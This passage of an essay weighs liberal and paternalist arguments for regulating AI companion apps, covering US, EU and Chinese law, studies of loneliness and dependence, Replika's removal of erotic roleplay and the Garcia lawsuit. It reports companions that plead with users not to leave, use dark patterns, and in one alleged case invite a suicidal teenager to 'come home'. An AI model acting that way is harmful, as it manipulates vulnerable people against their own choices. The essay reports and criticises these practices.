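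Of the 276 instances they counted, 87 involved hidden, missing or misleading information, and 100 involved the way the app presented choices, such as a large button for subscribing and a tiny "X" for declining. The other 89 fitted neither category. Paradot told the user it was forming memories, then asked for payment when the user tried to see them. Three apps gave the relationship a level, which rose with certain actions and unlocked features such as greater intimacy.

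When the researchers told each companion that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, most expressed sadness or pressed for a reason. Nomi's companion begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. These were single messages, and the whole evaluation covered a new user's experience in November 2025. It did not measure how the designs affected anyone. The count also depends on judgement, since the annotators sometimes disagreed about when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation.

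### Regulating the product without judging the relationship

These studies give liberals a reason to regulate companion apps without deciding whether it is good to love a chatbot. A user who says goodbye has chosen to leave, and a reply designed to prevent that works against the user's choice. Unlike Dworkin's smokers, who choose their cigarettes, the user has not chosen to receive a plea to stay. A rule against such pleas takes little from users who want to stay, since they can keep talking.

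Nobody wants to regulate human partners for saying "don't go yet", but there are reasons to treat AI companions differently. A girlfriend who says this normally means it, and the user can weigh her feelings against his own plans. If a companion says it needs him, the claim is probably false, and the company may earn money from the extra time.

A rule against clinginess is harder to justify to users who want a possessive character. Linky offers a category called "Yandere", a term from Japanese fiction for an obsessive and sometimes violent lover. For someone who chose such a character, a plea to stay is part of the story. A rule could respect that choice by limiting clinginess by default but letting users turn it on, while requiring the app to always close at once when asked.

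In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, the legal scholar Sue Anne Teo (2027) describes "emergent vulnerabilities", which arise through continued interaction and which nobody can fully specify in advance. Laws often protect fixed groups, such as children or people with a disability. A healthy adult with many friends belongs to no such group when he signs up, but he may depend on the companion a year later. His consent at sign-up is weak evidence that he will be able to leave at that point.

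Soft paternalism can accommodate users who become dependent over time, because Feinberg's test of whether a choice is voluntary enough applies to each choice separately, and a person who passes it at first can fail it months later. To apply the test, the provider would have to look for signs of dependence, which means analysing intimate conversations. A rule that makes leaving easy for everyone avoids this intrusion, since the provider need not know which users are vulnerable.

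### Rules that cover adults

The twelve American state laws, the EU's AI Act and China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services all protect adults, but against different flaws in how they choose.

| Defect | US state companion laws | EU AI Act | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance or deception | Notice that the user is talking to an AI | The same notice, unless the fact is obvious | The same notice |
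| Crisis | A protocol for suicidal users in all twelve states | No specific duty for companions | Help for the user, and a call to a guardian or emergency contact |
| Manipulation | Mostly rules for minors | A ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Bans on psychological manipulation and on obstructing exit |
| Compulsion | Mostly rules for minors | No specific duty for companions | A ban on inducing dependence, and a reminder every two hours |

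Disclosure is the easiest duty for a liberal to accept because it leaves every option open. Some states require a notice only at the start, while New York also requires one at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. According to Tobey and colleagues, Washington goes furthest, requiring providers to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user.

*Playing Games with My Heart* doubts that the one-off warning under the EU's AI Act is sufficient for apps that encourage long and intimate use. Repeating the warning can remind absorbed users of the time, but it does little for users like Li and Chen, who already know they are talking to an AI.

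Crisis duties go further because they require the provider to notice that something is wrong. The state protocols must detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help, and several also cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence to others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require providers to escalate their response when the signs are severe or recur. The user can still ignore the referral, so these duties interfere even less than Mill's officer does.

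Tobey and colleagues report that most of the American state laws on AI companions require reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency only for minors. The participants in De Freitas's experiments, however, were adults. Most of these laws would let a chatbot beg an adult not to log off, although general consumer protection law may still apply to the worst practices.

The EU's ban covers adults, and *Playing Games with My Heart* raises the possibility that some dark patterns fall under it. The ban applies only when a technique materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A plea that takes up a minute or two of the user's time would rarely qualify on its own. Teo argues that the Act is poorly suited to companions because their harms develop over time and within a relationship.

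### China's Interim Measures

Five Chinese departments issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and the Measures took effect on 15 July. The descriptions of the articles here follow City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools, unless these involve such interaction.

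Several provisions fit soft paternalism well. Article 8 prohibits psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and damages their rights. Article 19 requires providers to offer an easy way to exit and forbids them from using continued conversation to stop a user who asks to leave. That ban covers most of the goodbyes in De Freitas's audit without requiring anyone to define manipulation.

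Article 18 requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links this reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but the translated text applies it to all users. Users who seem dependent must also receive prominent reminders that the content is AI-generated.

The crisis duty in Article 13 is stronger than the American ones. If a user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide, or faces a serious loss of property, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details users must supply when they register. This could save lives, but users who expect the provider to contact someone they know may stop telling the app how they feel.

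Other provisions go beyond soft paternalism. Article 8 prohibits providers from pandering to users in a way that induces dependence and harms their real relationships. Article 10 bars providers from making the replacement of social contact a goal of their service. A soft paternalist would have no reason to object if an informed adult preferred an AI companion to other people and did not regret it. The provision makes more sense if the state regards human company as better for people whatever they prefer, or wants to protect social ties for society's sake.

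Xin (2026) draws a similar contrast in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"), which compares a draft of the Measures with the New York and California laws. In Xin's account, American law leaves the form and extent of the relationship to the user's rational choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese law treats the user as vulnerable and the relationship as part of a wider network of social ties and values. The contrast fits the rules for adults fairly well, though American states intervene much more when users are minors.

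The Measures also identify vulnerable people mainly by age, with special rules for minors and the elderly. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article on regulating these services more precisely, the legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise this as too simple and propose considering a person's mental state as well. Their proposal would cover some of the adults Teo has in mind, but providers would have another piece of sensitive information to collect.

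### The shutdowns of 2026

Article 14 of the Measures prohibits virtual partners and relatives only for minors, and no other provision bars adults from having a virtual partner. Yet three of China's largest technology companies removed features that adults were using for companionship.

Tencent was the first to remove custom characters, dropping them from its Yuanbao assistant in June, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that their Doubao and Qwen assistants would do the same by the 15th. Doubao cited "product function adjustments", but state media said the closures were meant to comply with the rules. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) reports that people also used the removed features to learn languages and write scenes, so the closures affected people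 who had no AI companion.

The companies probably did more than the Measures required because compliance was costly and the rules' limits were vague. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, and keeping the feature would have meant identifying minors and watching for dependence at that scale. Fines under the Measures reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a service to stop. ByteDance stayed in the business, giving users until 15 October to move their characters to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters.

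Many users did not accept this as a substitute. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that some uninstalled the apps in protest or tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere from old chat histories, while others urged people to call the authorities and the companies. Li told Sixth Tone that she understood the regulatory reasons but not the blunt way the platform ended the relationship. A doctoral researcher quoted in the same article called for better platform rules instead of outright bans, and for ways to save memories and move characters.

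The users' grief shows that they were attached to their companions, but not whether they were attached against their will. A critic of companions can take it as proof of the dependence that the Measures were meant to prevent. A defender can reply that people also grieve for friends and pets, and that here the closure caused the suffering.

### Official reasons and the birth rate

The official reasons are mostly paternalist. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, described the Measures as an effort to curb emotional dependency on companion bots. The Cyberspace Administration gave broader aims, including healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, according to Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). Interviewed there, Xin, a researcher at Fudan University, defended the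 Measures as a response to manipulation, addiction and suicide, but said the balance between autonomy and protection remained unsettled.

Many Chinese users suspect another motive, because China's population is falling and the government wants people to have more children. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that any app that keeps women too engaged to give birth "gets banned". Such remarks are not evidence of why officials acted. The Measures do not mention births or marriage, and they restrict virtual partners only for minors, while a rule written to raise the birth rate would probably restrict them for adults too. The ban on replacing social contact is compatible with the suspicion, but concern about isolation explains it equally well.

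If the suspicion were correct, the Measures would need a different defence, because a policy to raise the birth rate restricts users for the benefit of others. Such a policy would not satisfy Feinberg's harm principle either. A woman who stays home with a chatbot wrongs nobody by not having a child, since nobody has a right that she have one.

### The case for hard paternalism

The philosopher Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She relies on psychological research showing that people regularly misjudge how to get what they want. They give too much weight to the present and assume that bad outcomes will happen to someone else. Information often fails to correct these errors, so a smoker can read every warning and still act against her own aims. Conly concludes that the state may sometimes remove the bad option, and she would ban cigarettes.

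Conly sets four conditions for a law that protects adults from their own choices. The conduct it restricts must really conflict with people's long-term aims, the law must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and it must be at least as efficient as any alternative. These aims are the person's own, so the state may not ban something merely because officials find it unworthy.

Suppose a legislature limited romantic companions to one hour a day. The law might help a woman who wants to marry but keeps putting off dating because her companion is easier, but it would hurt a widower who has no wish to remarry and likes the company in the evening. Almost all smokers want to avoid lung cancer, whereas companion users share no comparable aim, so Conly's first condition is much harder to meet. The second is doubtful too, because users could turn to a general assistant or run a model on their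 own computer.

Some defenders of regulation do not rely on the claim that users make mistakes. Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* argues that family law already gives the state an interest in fostering stable, positive relationships, because they help people flourish, and in addressing abusive ones, often by correcting an imbalance of power. Huntington would extend both interests to relationships with AI. Correcting the imbalance between a company and an attached user fits the liberal case against manipulation. Fostering good relationships requires a view of which ones are good, and liberals will resist using that view to limit adults' choices, since family law leaves people free to stay single or to love someone who is bad for them.

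Mill replied to hard paternalists that people usually know their own circumstances better than anyone else and care more about the result, so society is likely to interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. Song, for example, had no friends of her own age when she moved to Chengdu for her first job, but she could talk to an AI companion. A legislator who judged the companion against a circle of close friends would be assuming an alternative she did not have.

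Conly can answer that Mill was too optimistic and the evidence of bias has weakened his claim. Feinberg's objection does not depend on people choosing well. He compared personal autonomy to the sovereignty of a nation, which a wiser neighbour may not invade to govern it better. Conly thinks this puts respect for people's choices above what they care about. The disagreement is partly about what we owe someone who is making a mistake, so better studies of AI companions would not settle it.

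If liberals call every biased choice involuntary, soft paternalism would permit nearly everything that Conly wants, because everyone has these biases. It is more plausible to treat ordinary impatience as part of normal choice and to reserve interference for severe failures of control.

People who distrust their own habits can also restrict themselves. Dworkin used the example of Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged for release. A law could require companion apps to let users set a daily limit that they cannot lift until the next morning. The woman who wants to marry could set one without affecting the widower. The option would help Chen only if she decided in a calmer moment that she wanted to stop.

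## What studies show about harm to adult users

Any paternalist case for restricting AI companions, soft or hard, depends on how they affect their users. Randomised trials give the best evidence of cause because they assign people to chatbots by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The trials so far have lasted weeks, and none has assigned anyone to romance or sexual roleplay. Surveys and users' own accounts cover longer periods and more intimate use, but it is harder to tell from them whether the companion caused what people report.

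### Randomised trials

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran the trial. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

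The differences between the groups were small. For the same amount of use, people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Across all groups, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

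People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and seeing less of other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led to longer conversations. OpenAI's paper on the project, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), explains that the two questions the researchers registered in advance were about voice and topic, rather than time spent. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, while the adult in case 2 talks to a companion for hours.

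Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's warmth using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, express emotions and show interest in the relationship, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. A census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional topics or British politics.

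Warm versions of the chatbot had no discernible effect on emotional or social health compared with cold ones. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm from using a warm version for four weeks was probably tiny. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, a month earlier. This suggests that they missed a benefit rather than were harmed, although the researchers had not randomised people between the two studies.

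Warmth did increase attachment. On 100-point scales, people with a warm chatbot were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But the appeal of warmth faded, with participants rating warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session and only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which also occurs in addiction.

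Twenty-three percent of participants were classified as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person showed this pattern. When warmth was combined with emotional topics, as it usually is in a companion, there was one additional person for every 11. The pattern is a possible sign of dependence, not a diagnosis, and a person could show it while working, sleeping and seeing friends as before. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness about that loss.

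Neither trial used a companion app or compared people who had a chatbot with people who had none. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did both, comparing Replika with word games over three weeks. It found no overall effect on relationships and no difference in loneliness between the groups. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week and after two, but the difference had gone by the end.

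Users who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had helped their relationships more, but they did not score significantly better on a separate scale of social health, so people's impressions of a companion's effects may be unreliable. Only 155 people completed the trial, which gave it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

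A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes two further studies. In one, people who texted an AI companion every day had a smaller drop in loneliness than people who texted a randomly chosen person, though the human pairs had also met briefly in person. In the other, college students who received a wellness companion for six weeks had better wellbeing than students who did not. The app was designed to improve wellbeing, so the result may not apply to companions sold for romance.

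### Relief that lasts for an evening

Experiments on single conversations give more favourable results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube.

In a seven-day experiment, people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot than before it. The average drop was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, though larger than they had expected. But loneliness in the control group also declined over the week, so the general decline was probably an effect of taking part in the study. The chatbot provided relief after a conversation, but a week of conversations did not clearly produce a lasting improvement.

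This fits the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warm chatbots improved people's mood during conversations but not their wellbeing after a month. The relief still has value, since a widower who feels less alone every evening gains something even if a questionnaire shows no change at the end of the month.

In earlier research cited by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, some Replika users reported a much larger benefit, a reduction in suicidal thoughts. These users could not know what would have happened without the app, and research on users can miss people who tried it and quit. But if even a few are right that it helped, a ban would do serious harm.

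### Why lonely users do not prove that companions cause loneliness

Surveys often find that heavy or emotionally dependent users are worse off than other people. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions. Self-selection makes these findings hard to interpret. Lonely people have more reason to seek a companion, so users would be lonelier on average even if companions had no effect.

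A survey could find that companion users are much lonelier than non-users even if companions reduce loneliness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely, and that 40 percent of the lonely adults and 10 percent of the others start using companions. There are then 80 lonely users and 80 who are not lonely, so half of users are lonely, compared with 14 percent of non-users, before companions have any effect. If companions then end loneliness for a quarter of the lonely users, 37.5 percent of users are still lonely.

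Following the same people over time lets researchers see which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use increased also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey, which suggests that each increases the other.

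The second finding relied on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and that social use included asking for advice on life decisions. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

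*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and followed up with 439 of them after an average of 12 months. The researchers measured wellbeing with a questionnaire on psychological and social thriving. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, once they allowed for wellbeing at the start and use at the end. But heavy users at the start tended to remain heavy users, and those who were more engaged at the end had lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link.

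That link is very small. Chatting one standard deviation more intensively went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less time with people went with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a difference in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the researchers measured time with people and final wellbeing in the same survey. Someone who became depressed might have withdrawn from friends and turned to the chatbot as a result.

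### Evidence on romance and sex

The trials and long surveys do not isolate romantic or sexual use. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 4 percent of the people still using chatbots at follow-up described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner. Researchers who study romantic use on its own have mostly interviewed users or read their posts.

*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. In 71 percent of the posts, the writer mentioned no harm. Emotional dependency or addiction appeared in 9.5 percent, and confusion about reality or detachment from it in 4.6 percent. About 1 percent explicitly described replacing human relationships with AI ones. These are shares of posts, not people, and people who gave up on AI romance are less likely to post there. *Technically Love* (2026), which covers a wider Reddit discussion of AI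 romance, found more ambivalence. Some people described emotional support, but many said their satisfaction had declined, and others blamed AI companions for psychological harm or trouble with human partners.

Interviews help explain why averages may hide large effects in both directions. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in AI romances, concludes that the same system can intensify whatever emotional state a user brings to it. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes young adults who mostly thought their AI partners had been good for them. One woman said her companion helped her keep taking her medication. A man said his had helped him manage stress, and he stopped both his medication and his therapy. We can't tell from an interview whether he had recovered or had given up treatment he needed.

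*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest collection of posts, with 248,830 from seven Reddit communities up to October 2025. The researchers used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between people and companions and to label the companion's role in each. The companion was a friend in 36 percent of interactions and a romantic partner in 31 percent, and the other roles included coach, therapist and guardian. They also used the model to identify six signs of behavioural addiction, such as using the chatbot to change one's mood, anxiety when away from it, failed attempts to quit and disruption to daily life.

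This study separates romance from other kinds of companionship, but not sexual roleplay from romance. The model labeled 38 percent of interactions with romantic partners as showing mood modification and 15 percent as showing strong attachment. Disruption to daily life was more common with coaches (25 percent) and guardians (19 percent) than with romantic partners. The researchers nevertheless give romantic companions as an example of a high-risk role that might need stricter rules. If disruption is the main concern, their results give little reason to single out romance.

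The percentages do not show how many users are addicted. In one example, a woman sent her AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was then "blushing and squirming" and distracted at work. The researchers count this as two signs of addiction, but it could also describe the start of a human romance. Independent annotators agreed with the model's labels for addiction signs about 80 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit may also over-represent people with extreme experiences.

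There is even less direct evidence on case 1, an adult's sexual roleplay with a fictional adult. None of these studies compares the wellbeing of people who use companions for sex with that of similar people who don't. The closest thing to a test came when a company removed sexual roleplay.

### Replika removes erotic roleplay

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. De Freitas and colleagues write in *Lessons From an App Update* that the regulator cited reports of minors accessing sexually inappropriate content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

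The company strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that used to join in now replied "let's change the subject". The order covered only Italian data and concerned children, so adults in other countries lost the feature because of a problem that effective age checks might have solved. In the Chinese shutdowns of 2026, companies also removed more than the rules clearly required.

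In May 2025, the regulator, Garante privacy, announced that it had fined Luka €5 million. It found that in February 2023 the company had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. It also found the newer age checks deficient. An appeal was pending when the fine was announced. In these findings, which concern privacy and the protection of minors, the regulator did not condemn sexual roleplay between an adult and a chatbot.

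De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the removal. They found reactions typical of losing a partner, including mourning and worse mental health. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In a separate survey of 101 Replika users from Reddit, people felt closer to their companion than to their closest human friend, which helps explain the strong reaction.

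Other researchers describe similar distress. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, cites a study in which users called the removal a betrayal and treated the lost features as part of who their companion was. The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* reports on a study of 29 people in romances with Replika, some of whom described emotional breakdowns after the update. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term companion users for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. They distinguish a risk of harm, such as growing dependency, from harm that has already happened, such as distress at losing a companion.

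The removal gives better evidence of cause than most surveys, because it was sudden and users did not choose it. The posts still can't show how many people suffered, since upset users had more reason to write. They also can't show whether having a companion's affection was good for users, because people can suffer from losing something harmful, as smokers do when they run out of cigarettes. But a legislator who plans to take something away has to count the suffering this will cause, whether or not people were wise to become attached.

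On 24 March, about seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let only people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version of their companion, including erotic roleplay. Lange argues that the underlying problem remains, because a provider can rewrite a companion at any time and nobody within the relationship can answer for the change. On this view, it is wrong, other things being equal, to encourage commitment in a relationship that a company controls in this way.

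Feinberg would also ask whether Luka wronged its users. Erotic roleplay was a paid feature, and subscriptions ranged from $19.99 a month to $299.99 for life. People who had paid in advance for a sexual relationship with a chatbot and then lost it can fairly claim that the company broke its agreement with them.

### What this evidence can justify

Nearly all these studies measure the user's own loneliness, dependence or wellbeing, so even if every worrying result were correct, the harm principle would give no reason to stop a competent adult from using a companion. The finding about less time with other people comes closest to showing harm to others, since friends may miss the user's company, but they have no right to it. The principle does apply to a provider that wrongs its users, for instance by deceiving them or taking away what it sold them.

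Soft paternalism can support more, because some of these findings are hard for users to discover in advance. Someone who enjoys the first week with a warm chatbot may not expect the enjoyment to fade while the attachment grows. A notice could explain this, probably more usefully after a few weeks than at sign-up, when the user has no attachment to examine. The notice would have to be accurate. A label saying that companions cause loneliness would overstate the findings and could put off people whom a companion would have helped.

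Even a hard paternalist would need much stronger evidence to justify banning adults' romances with AI companions. The least favourable figure from Kirk and colleagues is one additional case of possible dependence for every 11 people. At that rate, a ban that worked perfectly would restrict 11 people to prevent one case, which might or might not have made that person's life worse. The other ten would lose whatever comfort the companion gave them. The figure also comes from a comparison of warm and cold chatbots, so it might support making companions less clingy by default more readily than it supports a ban.

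The evidence does not show that companions are safe for everyone. No trial has tested using one for several hours a day for a year, as in case 2. Trials of this size are also likely to miss rare disasters. If a companion contributed to a suicide in one user out of 10,000, a trial of 2,028 people would probably contain no such case, but a million users would include about 100. That possibility supports crisis protocols, which could prevent a grave harm while restricting other users little. It also supports longer studies of heavy users that record romance and sexual roleplay separately.

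If a regulator restricts a feature, the Replika episode is a reason to avoid removing it suddenly. A restriction takes away an option from people who have never had an AI partner, but it may cause something like bereavement in a person who has spent two years with one. The rule could therefore apply to new users first, or give existing users time to save their conversations and prepare for the change.

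## Rules for minors and their cost to adults

Nearly everyone who opposes paternalism towards adults accepts it for children, so case 6, the 15-year-old user, produces more agreement than the other cases. But a provider can't treat a 15-year-old differently until it knows which users are 15. Rules for minors therefore also affect adults, who may have to prove their age or accept a chatbot designed for children.

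### Why Mill exempts children

Mill limits the harm principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties" and lets the law set the age at which that begins. He expects adults to know their own interests and learn from argument. A child may not yet be able to do either, so Mill thinks society must protect children from their own actions as well as from other people.

Mill also denied liberty to what he called "backward states of society". Hardly anyone would defend that now, and it shows that a claim of immaturity can be used to deny liberty to whole societies, adults included. An age limit is cruder than assessing each person's judgement, but officials can't easily extend it to adults whose choices they dislike.

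Consent also works differently for a child. A competent adult who agrees to sexual roleplay is not wronged by it, so any damage to that adult is not harm in Feinberg's sense. Because a 15-year-old's agreement does not have the same effect, a provider that damages him with sexual roleplay has harmed another person, and even a strict liberal can support a law against it. Moralists can support the same law because they think the conduct is bad for anyone and worse for someone whose character is still forming.

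### Where liberals and moralists still differ

Liberals justify restricting minors by their lack of capacity, a reason that weakens as they grow up. Moralists object to the conduct itself, including when adults engage in it. The two are therefore likely to disagree about 16- and 17-year-olds.

Different mental capacities mature at different ages. Grace Icenogle, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries and reported in 2019 that the ability to reason calmly reached adult levels at about 16, while self-restraint in emotional situations kept developing past 18. A 16-year-old may understand a warning about AI companions as well as her mother does and still find it harder to log off. This supports protecting older teenagers from manipulation more than it supports banning every kind of companion.

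Existing age limits can be cited on both sides. England's age of consent is 16, so if romantic chatbots were banned for under-18s, a 17-year-old could legally have a sexual relationship with a person but not a romance with a chatbot. Defenders of the ban can reply that a chatbot, unlike a human partner, is run by a company that profits from the user's attention, and that the age limit for pornography is already 18.

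People also disagree about how much say parents should have. When the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling sexual magazines to minors in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), it noted that parents could still buy them for their children. A flat ban on companions for minors leaves parents no such choice. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects on related grounds to one of the federal bills. Mill deferred less to parents. He complained that people treated a man's children as literally "a part of himself", and he wanted the state to step in when parents failed their children.

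Feinberg argued in a 1980 essay that a child has a "right to an open future", which adults hold in trust until the child can choose. An AI companion that keeps a lonely boy from learning to make friends could narrow his future. A rule could also narrow a boy's future if it made the provider tell his hostile parents that he had been asking the companion about being gay.

Nonsexual affection is the hardest part of case 6. Someone who worries mainly about sexual corruption has little reason to stop a 15-year-old from calling a chatbot her friend. A liberal who worries about dependence, or a moralist who thinks friendship with a machine is counterfeit, may have more reason.

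### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. The main ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. At that stage the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so it made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

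According to Garcia, Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for ages 12 and up, and was addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual, and one character asked him to stay faithful to her. He spent more time alone and left his basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In their last exchange, shortly before his death, he told the character that he could "come home" to her right then, and she asked him to.

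The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted one part of this argument, holding that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, just as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert the rights of its young male customers.

That right matters only if a chatbot's output is speech, and Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it is. The defendants had compared their characters to video games and social media, which courts protect. In her view, they had not explained how the characters were similar in the ways that justify protection, such as communicating ideas. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to a language model.

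People on both sides have described the ruling as broader than it was. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, says in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* that the judge found chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires, but she left the question open. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the decision unfortunate, and the free speech group FIRE supported the company's request for an immediate appeal (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). FIRE argues that the law must protect AI output as it protects expression made with any other tool. Its argument is strong for a story that the user helps a companion to write, since the user has an interest in reading the replies even if nobody intended them.

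Conway also held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims concern defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included characters that imitated human mannerisms and the lack of age checks, a way to report problems, and an option to exclude indecent content. This distinction lets a court hold a company responsible for how it built a companion without judging whether romantic content is suitable.

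Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was not directed at Garcia. The surviving claims included negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices, and violation of a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for viewers under 16.

Garcia settled with all the remaining defendants before the case reached a jury, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026. CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The filings did not disclose the terms, according to the Associated Press (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen it. So no higher court ruled on whether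 the chatbot's output was speech, and nobody proved or disproved in court that the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

### What the companies changed

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then closed the feature to them in late November, though they could still make stories and videos with characters. The ban covers friendship as well as romance. A few weeks' notice was better than the sudden change at Replika, but the ban still ended relationships that some teenagers valued.

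OpenAI chose to keep teenagers as users but give them a separate service, ChatGPT for Teens, for ages 13 to 17. OpenAI says this version has stronger protections and a focus on learning. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company would try to enrol all young users automatically from 18 August.

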